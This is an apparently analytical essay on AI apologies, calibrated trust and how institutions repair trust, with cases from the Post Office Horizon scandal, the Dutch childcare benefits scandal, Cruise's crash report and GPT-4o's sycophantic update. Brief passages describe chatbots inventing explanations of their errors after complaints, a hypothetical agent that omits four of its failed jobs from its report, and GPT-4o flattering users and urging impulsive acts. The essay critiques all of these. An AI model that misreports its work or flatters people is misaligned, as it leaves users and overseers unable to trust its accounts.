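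The most useful experiment would test whether a message helps people trust the more reliable machine. Suppose two hospitals have tools that each missed a tumour on an image from an old scanner. One developer has since retrained its tool, which now errs on 2 scans in 100, while the other has changed nothing and its tool still errs on 10. If both tools display the same apology and radiologists' trust in each rises equally, the apology has repaired trust without improving its calibration. A message that identified the scanner and gave the tool's error rate on that scanner's images before and after any change should raise trust only in the retrained tool, provided somebody had checked the figures.

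## Should a machine apologise?

In October 2024, a user told Microsoft's chatbot Copilot that one of its recent answers had been wrong and had lost them $130. Copilot did not know whether it had made a mistake, but it replied that it was really sorry and that it understood how frustrating this could be. It asked what the topic had been, and added that the user's trust was important to it.

In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) collect exchanges like this one and conclude that chatbot apologies are "bullshit". They take the word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech made without concern for whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

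They admit that the word "bullshit" doesn't strictly fit an apology. An apology can be sincere or insincere but not true or false, so it makes no sense to fault somebody for not caring whether theirs was true. They suggest widening the definition, because an apology also implies an account of who did what to whom, and that account can be wrong. Copilot's apology was bullshit in this wider sense, because it would have been the same whatever had happened.

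But this criticism would not apply to a scan-reading tool that apologised only after a biopsy had confirmed a missed tumour. To show that no current machine can apologise, Magnus and colleagues have to argue that a machine is not the kind of thing that can apologise.

### What a serious apology requires

The philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal that he calls the categorical apology. Somebody who makes one accepts responsibility, acknowledges the harm, names the principle that made it wrong, feels sorry and resolves not to do it again. At the other extreme is a bank's recorded apology to callers on hold, which the bank could replace with music and lose little. Most human apologies fall short of Smith's ideal, so a chatbot's failure to meet it does not prove that it can't apologise at all. The argument that it can't rests on three requirements: the apologiser must understand the wrong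 as its own, other people must be able to hold it to account, and it must be able to change.

The argument about understanding depends on the word "I". Someone who hears "I am angry" comes to believe that the speaker is angry, not that he is angry himself. A chatbot produces "I" because the people who wrote its training texts did, and Magnus and colleagues think that repeating other people's first-person sentences cannot give it beliefs about itself. This conclusion seems hasty, since children also learn the word by copying and still form beliefs about themselves.

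The chatbots' behaviour is better evidence. When a user asked Google's Gemini why it had assumed that a surgeon was a man, it blamed "a subconscious bias on my part", as a person might. Another chatbot, running on the Llama model, declined to give links to its sources, saying they might infringe copyright. When the user objected, it withdrew that explanation and said that its training data contained no web addresses. It apologised every time. The new explanation followed a complaint, not new information, so the user had little reason to believe it. Both examples date from 2024, and today's models are much more capable, but a fluent account of an error still needs checking.

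Accountability is the strongest of the three requirements, because it doesn't depend on what goes on inside the system. Accepting an apology means treating the other party as answerable for what it did. Integrity Institute's *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology* criticises Anthropic for giving its chatbot Claude the discretion of a professional, although Claude has no licence to revoke and no liability. The developer could withdraw or retrain a faulty system, which looks a little like punishment, but the developer would bear the cost.

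A hospital has no feelings either, yet a patient may reasonably want it to apologise, since it can pay compensation and change its procedures. If so, the case against a machine apologising depends less on its lack of remorse than it first appears, and more on its lack of liability.

Whether a machine can meet the requirement that an apologiser be able to change depends on the system. Magnus and colleagues point out that many chatbots keep nothing once a conversation ends, and that users may not know whether theirs keeps anything. But a chatbot with a memory can improve for one person. If it gave a user the wrong closing time for a pharmacy, it could store a note to check the pharmacy's own page, and the user could see the next week whether it did. Retraining can change a system for everyone, but the developer decides whether to do it, and the version that apologised may no longer be in use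 when the new one is released.

Magnus and colleagues reply that a system's later improvement does not show that its apology expressed a change of heart. They are right, but most people who depend on a system need the improvement more. Neither memory nor retraining provides someone who is accountable for the mistake.

A defender could say that users know all this and play along. Fintan Mallory has argued that people who read a chatbot's factual claims engage in make-believe, much as someone might use Orion's belt to point out a part of the sky without believing in Orion. The pretence is useful because it directs attention to something real. Magnus and colleagues think that pretending to receive an apology directs attention only to an imaginary chatbot with regrets.

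They allow one exception. If a system apologised more profusely for more serious mistakes, and refused to apologise when it had been right, people could learn something about the world from its apologies, so the apologies might still be worth having.

### What a plain correction can do

Harland, Dazeley and colleagues are more hopeful in *AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on apologies by AI systems. They say an apology can comfort the person harmed, show that the offender accepts a shared standard of behaviour, and explain what went wrong and what to expect next. The explanation is the best reason for a machine to apologise, because the recipient can use it to judge how much to trust the system.

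Their review breaks an apology into twelve components. Most of the informative ones would work just as well in a correction that never uses the word "sorry":

| Component | What the scan-reading tool might display | Would an apology add anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation: what happened, and its effect | "The tool did not mark a shadow on the scan of 3 March. The patient received an all-clear." | No |
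| Explanation | "The image came from an older scanner, on which the tool misses more tumours." | No, but somebody has to confirm the cause |
| Reform | "The tool now sends every image from that scanner for a second reading." | No, and the radiologist can check that it does |
| Repair | "This scan is now first in the queue." | No |
| Responsibility | "The log shows no mark on this scan at any time." | Something: the log can locate the error, but it can't accept blame |
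| Moral admission, regret, a request for forgiveness | Nothing | Yes, if it comes from the hospital or the developer |

The details of an apology matter more for a machine like this than for most people who make mistakes. Harland and colleagues give the example of Taylor, a café server who looks at a phone and spills coffee on a customer's book. A short apology and an offer to replace the book can be enough, since the customer can see the damage. The radiologist can't see a tumour that nobody has found, so a short apology would leave out the information she needs.

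According to the review, to apologise properly a system needs to work out how its behaviour caused the harm, explain why it behaved that way, and adapt. It also needs to detect the error if nobody reports it. Issuing a correction takes the same abilities, so replacing the apology with a plainer message would not make the system easier to build. The tool that missed the tumour fails to detect its error, since it would have marked the shadow if it had recognised it.

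Harland and colleagues also hold that only an agent that understands and controls its actions can validly admit responsibility. Their view is therefore closer to that of Magnus and colleagues than their optimism suggests. The two groups differ mainly over whether a system should use the form of an apology before it meets the conditions for one.

A correction offers no comfort. People in the experiments sometimes preferred a sympathetic message, even though most of them saw the chatbot as a program or as the work of its makers. Saying "sorry" for a wrong booking time is a harmless courtesy. But Magnus and colleagues warn that a rote apology after a serious harm may be insulting, and the patient with the missed tumour would be right to feel insulted. They mention the option of building chatbots that never say "I", which would also prevent them from seeming to apologise. They don't insist on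 it, because apologies that reliably matched the seriousness of errors might one day be easier to use than a bare notice.

### When the right message lowers trust

Researchers usually count a message as successful if trust goes up. Suppose a message raises everybody's trust by the same amount, whether or not the system deserves it. If the tool is right on 90 scans in 100 and the message adds 6 points to a radiologist's estimate of that figure, the effect on her calibration depends on where she started:

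| Her estimate after the failure | Her estimate after the message | Distance from 90 before | Distance from 90 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 86 | 10 | 4 |
| 88 | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| 93 | 99 | 3 | 9 |

In general, if the true figure is *R* and the message raises each person's estimate by *d*, it helps only people whose estimate is below *R* − *d*/2, which in this case is 87. It makes everyone else's estimate less accurate. Repair is therefore a sensible goal only when people have overreacted to a failure. A developer seldom knows whether they have, and it has a commercial reason to assume so.

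A radiologist seldom hears about the tumours her AI tool misses, so she probably overestimates its reliability. Learning of a missed tumour gives her a rare chance to correct that estimate, and a soothing message would waste it. A warning such as "Do not rely on this tool for images from the old scanner" would lower her trust and might save a patient.

Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust is sometimes the right attitude even towards a system that works as it should. They imagine a health insurer that scores customers' risk of future illness and uses the scores to raise premiums or refuse cover. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the insurer makes money by overestimating her risk and she can't see how the system calculates her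 score. She may also think that no machine should make such a decision.

Recalibration has this problem too. If calibration means matching trust to performance, and the insurer's scores are accurate, the customer is wrong to distrust them, even though her distrust protects interests that accuracy doesn't measure. A better goal after a failure would be for each person to know what the system does well, where it fails and whom it serves. By that standard, an explanation that gave the customer a new reason for distrust would have succeeded.

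A person can also trust and distrust the same system, as when the radiologist accepts the tool's answers on large tumours but checks those on small ones. A single score would average the two and lose the useful information in each.

Paaßen and colleagues borrow a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann to explain why the affected person's position is different. For Luhmann, people take a *risk* when the possible damage comes from their own decision, and face a *danger* when it comes from outside. He links trust only to risk. The hospital takes a risk when it buys the tool, and the radiologist takes one when she follows it, but the patient faces a danger, because nobody asked him. Inviting him to trust the tool again would mean asking him to renew a decision he never made. He can, however, ask the hospital why it uses the tool.

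Distrust also has costs. In the psychological research that Paaßen and colleagues review, distrustful people did better than trusting ones in unusual situations where routine strategies fail, but distrust also leads people to reject correct information. The psychologist Ruth Mayo recommends pausing to judge whether something is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, though she notes that this helps only people who already know something about the subject. Many people who ask an AI system for advice lack that knowledge.

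Healthy distrust needs a test as much as warranted trust does. Jacovi and colleagues would test warranted trust by making a system worse and seeing whether trust falls. The equivalent test for the insurer would be to ban it by law from using the scores to set premiums or refuse cover. If the customer's distrust came from the insurer's incentives, the ban should reduce it. If it didn't, the distrust would have been about something else or nothing in particular.

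### What developers ask of their models

Developers write down how they want their models to behave, and these documents cover mistakes. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is to "be honest and transparent". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An update in August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

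Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one of the Spec's new examples, in which a traveller wants ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means. The airline waives the fee only for bereaved passengers, and ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to give a plain correction, admitting that it failed and asking whether the traveller is willing to pay.

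The Spec also covers failures that users might never notice. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that models should make their actions legible and flag any evidence that they are misaligned, meaning that they behave in ways people don't intend. But users can now override the principle "Control and communicate side effects", which nobody could override before, so a user could tell the model not to mention side effects. This may change little in practice, since users could already accept most side effects, but it matters if the effects fall on somebody else.

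Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to be honest and not to undermine human oversight. Anthropic concedes that training may not achieve this, and promises to be open about "the ways in which Claude's behavior comes apart from our intentions", for example in its published reports on its models. People can hold the company to that promise.

Anthropic also warns in the constitution that training Claude to follow a narrow rule can change its behaviour much more widely. For example, if Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when that was no use to the person, it might come to care more about covering itself than about meeting people's needs. By the same reasoning, a model that learned to apologise at every complaint might learn to placate people in general, which would make its admissions worth less.

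OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. The company is exploring new training methods to help them learn the Spec's principles.

A model that leaves out a failure can damage the calibration of a person's trust more than one that reports the failure without apologising. Suppose an AI agent does 100 jobs for someone and can't finish 10 of them because of obstacles. If it reports all 10, the person can finish those and rightly treat the other 90 as done. If it reports only six, the person will think 94 are done when four of them aren't. The six admissions may even make the person more confident in the rest, because the agent seems honest about its failures.

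## How does an institution repair trust after its automated system has harmed people?

An AI agent that leaves four failed jobs out of its report misleads one user, but an institution that hides a fault in a system thousands of people depend on can go on harming them for years. When it admits the fault, it also has to answer for hiding it. This happened at the British Post Office, whose accounting software made honest people look like thieves, and at the Dutch tax office, which wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud.

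### Four stages of repair

Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), set out what an organisation should do after a failure serious enough to threaten its legitimacy. Their process has four stages, and a hospital whose AI tool had missed tumours might follow it like this:

| Stage | What the organisation should do | What the hospital might do |
|---|---|---|
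| Immediate response | Acknowledge the failure, express regret, promise an investigation and stop whatever is still causing harm | Tell patients about the missed tumours, and stop using the tool on images from the old scanner |
| Diagnosis | Find every cause, including those in management, and publish the findings | Find out who knew about the old scanner, and why radiologists had four minutes a scan |
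| Reform | Apologise for what the diagnosis revealed, compensate people and remove the causes | Pay the patients, recheck old scans and set a minimum reading time |
| Evaluation | Check whether the reforms worked, and adjust them | Count missed tumours every year |

An organisation seldom knows at first exactly what went wrong. Gillespie and Dietz therefore recommend that it express regret at once but apologise fully only after diagnosing the failure, because an early apology may put the blame in the wrong place. Waiting too long also does damage, because rumours spread while people lack an explanation.

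Some repair measures constrain the organisation, such as outside supervision, new rules and dismissals, which gives people less reason to fear a repeat. Others display good qualities, such as an apology, compensation or a kept promise. Gillespie and Dietz expect displays to work better after a competence failure than after an integrity failure, because a dishonest organisation can also make itself look honest. After an integrity failure, they think constraints will convince people more than displays will. They also expect people to give an organisation more credit for constraints it adopts voluntarily than for those imposed by a government.

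These are predictions, which Gillespie and Dietz based on earlier research and published accounts of corporate disasters. They also concern employees, who can often see whether a promised reform has happened, while a person claiming benefits can't. A later case study, Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey's *Organizational reintegration and trust repair after an integrity violation*, examined the merits of open investigations, accurate explanations, apologies, penance and systemic reforms after a fraud, but only at a single British utility company. The four stages are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a proven method.

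### Horizon

Horizon is ordinary accounting software, not AI. The Post Office introduced it in 1999, and Fujitsu developed and supported it. Sub-postmasters, mostly self-employed people who ran local branches, operated it. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the system showed a shortfall, and the sub-postmaster's contract required them to make up the difference.

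Faults in the Horizon software could produce shortfalls that did not exist. In one case that came to light in 2015, the screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash, and each further key press recorded the transfer again. Horizon recorded £32,000 where there was only £8,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

Nobody at a counter could tell a fault like this from a theft or a mistake. Fujitsu's engineers had a better chance because they could see the system's internal records. They could also alter a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble.

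The law made it harder for the accused sub-postmasters to defend themselves. Until the end of the 1990s, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer evidence had to prove that the computer was working properly. In 1999, a presumption that computers work correctly, unless there is evidence to the contrary, replaced that rule. Computer Weekly traces the change to a recommendation by the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had itself argued for the change and then used the new rule to win convictions.

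A sub-postmaster could in principle have shown that Horizon was faulty, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence.

Even without that obstacle, the presumption would mislead a court, because a system that is nearly always right can still be wrong in most of the cases that lead to a prosecution. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce accounts every month, and a fault creates a large false shortfall in one set of accounts out of 10,000. The system is right 99.99% of the time, yet it produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If ten sub-postmasters a year really do steal, more than half of the people under suspicion are innocent. The court needs to know how often the software causes the shortfalls it reports, and the system's overall reliability is a poor guide to that.

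Courts convicted more than 700 sub-postmasters between 2000 and 2015. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison, and others lost their savings, homes or families. Hyde (2026) reports in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* that at least seven people died by suicide. Horizon, the Post Office's computer system, is an extreme case of a moral crumple zone because sub-postmasters took the blame for a system they could neither inspect nor repair.

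### How denial changed the failure

All large software has bugs, so the false shortfalls began as a competence failure. If the Post Office had told sub-postmasters about the first ones, repaid their money and apologised, it would have had little more to explain than an embarrassing fault.

By 2013 the Post Office had strong reasons to doubt its prosecutions. Second Sight, the independent investigators it had hired, had reported problems with Horizon. One of the Post Office's barristers had warned that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence supported many prosecutions had not disclosed bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not tell the people it had convicted about this warning, and they learned of it only in 2020. In 2015 it dismissed Second Sight and ended a mediation scheme for sub-postmasters. When a group of sub-postmasters sued, it spent more than £100 million of public money trying to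 stop them from proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

Each of these decisions was a further failure, this time of integrity, because the people who made it knew about the problem or chose not to look. The bugs had taken money from sub-postmasters, but by staying silent, the Post Office left convicted people with criminal records after it had reason to think them innocent, and improving Horizon could not make up for that.

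Denial also changed how the Post Office could repair trust. After an honest mistake, it could have shown sub-postmasters that it was competent and meant well, but after years of denial they had reason to believe only people it did not control.

The Post Office's denials convinced courts, journalists and neighbours for more than a decade. Gillespie and Dietz do not think denial is a credible response to an organisation's failure, reasoning that the organisation is by definition at least partly responsible and that some employees will know enough to expose a cover-up. But the people who knew about the Post Office's faults mostly kept quiet, and the people harmed were outsiders who had never seen the records. The Post Office benefited from denial for as long as it could keep the evidence to itself, much as Kim and colleagues' experiment with job applicants would suggest.

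In December 2019 a High Court judge who had seen Fujitsu's internal records of the faults ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office could no longer credibly deny it.

A legal duty to disclose harm is one way to stop an institution from hiding it. Hospitals in England already have a duty of candour, which requires them to tell patients when their care has gone seriously wrong. The duty does not always work. In November 2026 the Public Service Ombudsman, which handles complaints about public services, began investigating repeated failures by NHS trusts to be open about avoidable harm.

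### What followed for the sub-postmasters

The Post Office skipped the first of the four stages, and a court began the second, diagnosis, for it. A public inquiry under the retired judge Wyn Williams, which started in 2020, took it much further. The inquiry questioned ministers, executives, lawyers and engineers in public, and so examined causes that a judgment about software could not cover. The Post Office's former general counsel, who lives in Australia, did not give oral evidence, and Williams had no adequate means of compelling her to. The solicitors' regulator has since referred her to a disciplinary tribunal over this, and a police investigation into the scandal continues.

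The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Many other sub-postmasters were too wary of courts to appeal. An ITV drama about the case caused an outcry in January 2024, and that May Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute. The act did not cover prosecutions by the benefits department, which, with the Post Office's support, had prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reported in July that the department's review was still moving slowly.

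Several compensation schemes had together paid £1,666 million by 31 July 2026, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The largest, for people who had covered false shortfalls, had paid £1,026 million of this. By 30 September the total was about £1,731 million, paid to more than 14,000 people. The government had settled 87% of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

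Hyde nevertheless describes the process as slow and adversarial, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. Much of the money that sub-postmasters won in their group action went to legal costs and the firms that had financed the case. By 30 June 2026, running the later schemes had cost a further £126.1 million in legal fees, excluding the fees of the claimants' own lawyers (UK government, *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026*, 2026). That is about £7.60 for every £100 that had reached claimants a month later.

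From November 2026, claimants who accepted a fixed £75,000 but think it undervalued their losses can ask an independent assessor to review their claims. In effect, the government is checking whether its own remedy worked, though years after the first payments. The Cabinet Office publishes a dashboard that tracks the inquiry's recommendations, last updated in October 2026 (Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026)). A voluntary restorative justice programme now offers postmasters and their families something other than money.

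Most of this money has come from taxpayers, because the government owns the Post Office. The head of Fujitsu's European business told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute. In June 2026 a committee of MPs was still urging Fujitsu to make an interim payment "immediately" (Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*). The deployer has paid first and left the share owed by Fujitsu, the developer, for later, which gives Fujitsu less reason to hurry.

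The system has changed more slowly than the treatment of the people it harmed. The judge in 2019 thought the latest version of Horizon far more robust than the early ones, but the Post Office was still extending Fujitsu's contract in 2025. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on whether the legal presumption that computers work correctly is still suitable. The consultation, which closed that April, did not itself change the rule. An investigation into older Post Office software, announced in October 2026, may show that the same problem predates Horizon.

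### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards childcare, which the tax office pays in advance and recovers if it has paid too much. From 2013 the office used a risk-scoring model to choose which claims to check. The model had learned from earlier claims which features tended to go with errors. It scored each claim, and the highest-scoring ones went to an official, who was not told why the model had picked them. One of the features it used was whether the claimant had Dutch nationality.

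The model only selected which parents to check. Officials stopped payments while they investigated, and parents could lose a whole year's allowance over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court upheld this strict reading of the law until 2019. Officials also recorded some parents as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", which took away their right to repay in affordable instalments. Some early cases involved no score, because officials pursued all the customers of a childcare agency they suspected.

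A typical family might therefore have had the bad luck to be selected by the model, and then faced an official who couldn't question the selection, a rule that made no allowance for small mistakes and a court that enforced the rule. Gillespie and Dietz expect serious failures to have several causes inside the organisation, and removing the model would have removed only one of the causes here.

The Dutch tax office falsely accused 26,000 families of fraud between 2005 and 2019, according to IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid*, and many lost their homes and jobs. Courts also placed more than 3,500 children in care after the accusations left their parents in financial trouble. An estimated 5% have returned home (EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire*). These figures do not show how many of the children would have gone into care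 anyway.

This case also involved denial. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, wrote in a memo that the office had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out.

The Dutch tax office's original wrong was more blameworthy than a software bug. However accurate its model was, the office disregarded what it owed families when it demanded tens of thousands of euros from a family over a clerical error, and when it treated nationality as a sign of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the office for its use of nationality. Concealment therefore made an existing integrity failure worse, whereas at the Post Office it caused most of the integrity failure.

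In December 2020 a parliamentary committee reported that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The resignation was a weaker display of responsibility than it sounds, because an election was already due two months later. Mark Rutte won it and returned as prime minister, leading the same four parties. Gillespie and Dietz note that an organisation can replace the people responsible with others who stand for different values. Palmen's appointment as state secretary in charge of the recovery operation, a post she now holds, is a clearer example of this than the resignation.

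### Compensation that caused new failures

The government promised in December 2020 to pay every recognised victim at least €30,000. A quick first check would decide who qualified, and a full assessment would follow for those who might deserve more. Palmen's answers to parliament in March 2026, which appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), give the results, mostly up to the end of 2025:

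| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Parents whom the state recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Recognised parents whom the quick check had turned down | 14,805 |
| Average compensation after the full assessment | about €40,400 |
| Compensation paid through these two steps | just over €1.7 billion |
| Total cost of the recovery operation | about €6.9 billion |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |
| Times a court had ordered a decision by a set date | 17,937 |
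| Times the operation missed that date | 14,083 |

The number of recognised parents is larger than 26,000 because the scheme also covers people who were hit hard by the strict rules but never accused of fraud.

The quick check put speed first, and as a result the state told about a third of the recognised victims, for a second time, that they had no case. Gillespie and Dietz warn that a hasty diagnosis can damage trust as much as a slow one, and the Dutch operation was both hasty and slow. It missed nearly four in five of the dates that courts had set, so parents who had won compensation for one unlawful act had to go to court over another. Each missed date can also cost the state a penalty payment. The remaining €5 billion or so was spent on clearing parents' debts, payments to their children, help from municipalities and running the operation, among other things.

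Nearly all the full assessments are now complete (1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)*, 2026), and the operation has moved on to further losses such as damage to health. Parents can claim for these through the government's website or through an independent foundation that interviews them about what happened. The foundation handles about 300 claims a month but needs to handle at least 675 for every parent to have an offer by the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*). It would need to handle about 10,000 claims in the 15 months from October 2026. At its present rate it would handle 4,500 in that time and not reach the last ones until the summer of 2029.

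Palmen told parliament in October that a year's delay would cost about €200 million, and the government already expects to miss its target (Dagblad010, *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*, 2026). The budget is approaching €12 billion (NPO Radio 1, *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*). Also in October, the government sent parliament a bill that would set out more clearly which steps parents go through and how long each may take (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

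Courts are also still finding people whom the scheme left out. On 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children of a victim, who had received between €6,000 and €8,000 each under a scheme for children. Their mother had received €197,092, all of which she said went to paying debts. The state kept taking money from her wages until 2022, the year after the government resigned over the scandal (De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*). The court called the family's case exceptional, so other children can't automatically rely on the ruling.

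Both governments have learned that the way they pay compensation also affects trust. The Public Service Ombudsman's *Compensation schemes are vital when the state fails*, a post about an event it held with Britain's National Audit Office, calls a compensation scheme "another encounter between the citizen and the state" that can compound the original failure or begin to put it right. A claimant who has to prove her losses to the institution that disbelieved her last time is in almost the same position as before. Having someone outside the institution decide the claim helps, but only if they decide it before she gives up.

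### New rules for public algorithms

The tax office dropped the risk-scoring model, and the Dutch government then tried to keep other agencies from making the same mistake. It published a method for assessing how an algorithm affects people's rights, opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022, and had the data protection authority coordinate their supervision from 2023. The European Union's AI Act treats systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk and requires public bodies to assess their effects on fundamental rights before using them.

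These measures mostly constrain agencies, as Gillespie and Dietz recommend after an integrity failure, but their effect depends on whether agencies can ignore them. The Netherlands' national coordinator against discrimination wanted a new discrimination test to be compulsory for state agencies, but the interior minister has kept it voluntary, IamExpat reports. An agency might earn more credit for taking part voluntarily, but the agencies with the most to hide are also the most likely to decline.

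When an automated system harms people, investigating only the agency responsible can leave the same fault in place at other agencies. After the Dutch benefits scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021, some people lost trust in all government algorithms, and later findings showed that in this case they were not overreacting. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six fell short of basic requirements. In 2024 the government apologised again, this time because the agency that pays student grants had used a risk profile that led it to check students with a migration background far more often than others. The agency had continued to do so until 2023.

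### Did trust come back?

The official figures in both countries mostly count payments, claims and delays, which don't measure trust. When members of parliament asked how many victims had received enough help to get on with their lives, Palmen replied that no figure could answer the question. The operation does survey parents' satisfaction, but only among those who use the government's own website for further losses, and a parent can be satisfied with the website without trusting the tax office.

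Continued use of the benefits system is even weaker evidence that trust has been repaired, because more than 6 million Dutch households depend on it for help with costs such as rent, childcare and health care (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). General surveys of trust in government would not settle the question either, because the pandemic and several changes of government in the same years could also have affected the results.

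In 2024 the polling firm YouGov surveyed current sub-postmasters for the Horizon inquiry. Most of those who answered said they had found unexplained discrepancies in their accounts since 2020, after the judgment and with a version of the software that the judge had thought much better. Some of these discrepancies were probably human error, but a sub-postmaster who knows what happened to her predecessors can hardly be expected to assume so. Nothing in the survey suggests that trust has returned.

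Dutch parents can claim for further losses in two ways, and their choice is more revealing because here they have an alternative to the government. They can get an offer through the government's website within about a month, while the foundation takes three to six months, depending on whose estimate is right. Four in five parents choose the foundation. Some probably expect more money from it, and some want to tell their story to a person. Still, most are willing to wait months longer to have somebody other than the government hear their claim, five years after the government resigned and with billions of euros already spent.

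## How does a developer repair trust after its AI product has failed?

Unlike the sub-postmasters and the Dutch parents, an AI company's customers can usually go elsewhere, so the company has a reason to deal with a failure quickly. But it knows far more about the product than anyone who might question its account. Cruise, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to explain a failure that outsiders could see only in part.

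### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). According to Cruise, the taxi could not avoid hitting her. It then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

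The software was easier to fix. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would stay put after a crash like this one.

Cruise's incomplete account of the crash was harder to put right. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff planned to show a 45-second video of the crash without explaining it, but connection problems cut it short, as Electrek (2024) reports, and they did not mention the dragging themselves. Cruise also omitted the dragging from its statements to journalists and from a written report to the federal road safety agency, which requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars.

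On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Self Drive News attributes the suspension to the details Cruise had withheld. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. Its chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). They criticised the company's leaders and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators but found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024). Cruise published the 195-page report in January 2024. By then, a judge at the state's utilities regulator had ordered the company to file it with a settlement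 offer, according to what Cruise told the regulator.

The report had two weaknesses as a way of regaining trust. First, the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) noticed in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but did not mention GM's. Second, few people seem to have read it. The engineer Dan Luu went through five news stories about the report and thought four were probably written by people who had not opened it.

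The finding about deception looked weaker still in November 2024, when Cruise admitted, in a deal with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, which is hard to do without intending to mislead. The lawyers were working for Cruise when they interviewed its employees, whereas the prosecutors could threaten the company with a trial.

Cruise paid $500,000 under that deal, $1.5 million to the road safety agency and $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator, a total of about $2.1 million. That was about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could not run its business in San Francisco without them, and it never got them back.

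In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so lost trust may not be the whole reason. But while Cruise was testing again with human drivers on board, its rival Waymo was selling driverless rides in San Francisco.

Most of Cruise's response after October fits Gillespie and Dietz's account of trust repair: an investigation, a published diagnosis, dismissals and a software fix. But Cruise took these steps after regulators had caught it leaving something out. The recall dealt with the dragging, which was a competence failure. The omission was an integrity failure, and a report that Cruise itself had commissioned was poor evidence that the company had become honest.

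### OpenAI

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the chatbot started to flatter people. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the chatbot had also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users noticed almost at once and posted examples, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

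OpenAI first explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and it promised to adjust its training, add more protections for honesty and let more users test models before release. The programmer Simon Willison called this post "relatively thin". On 2 May OpenAI published a longer one, which he welcomed and compared to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*).

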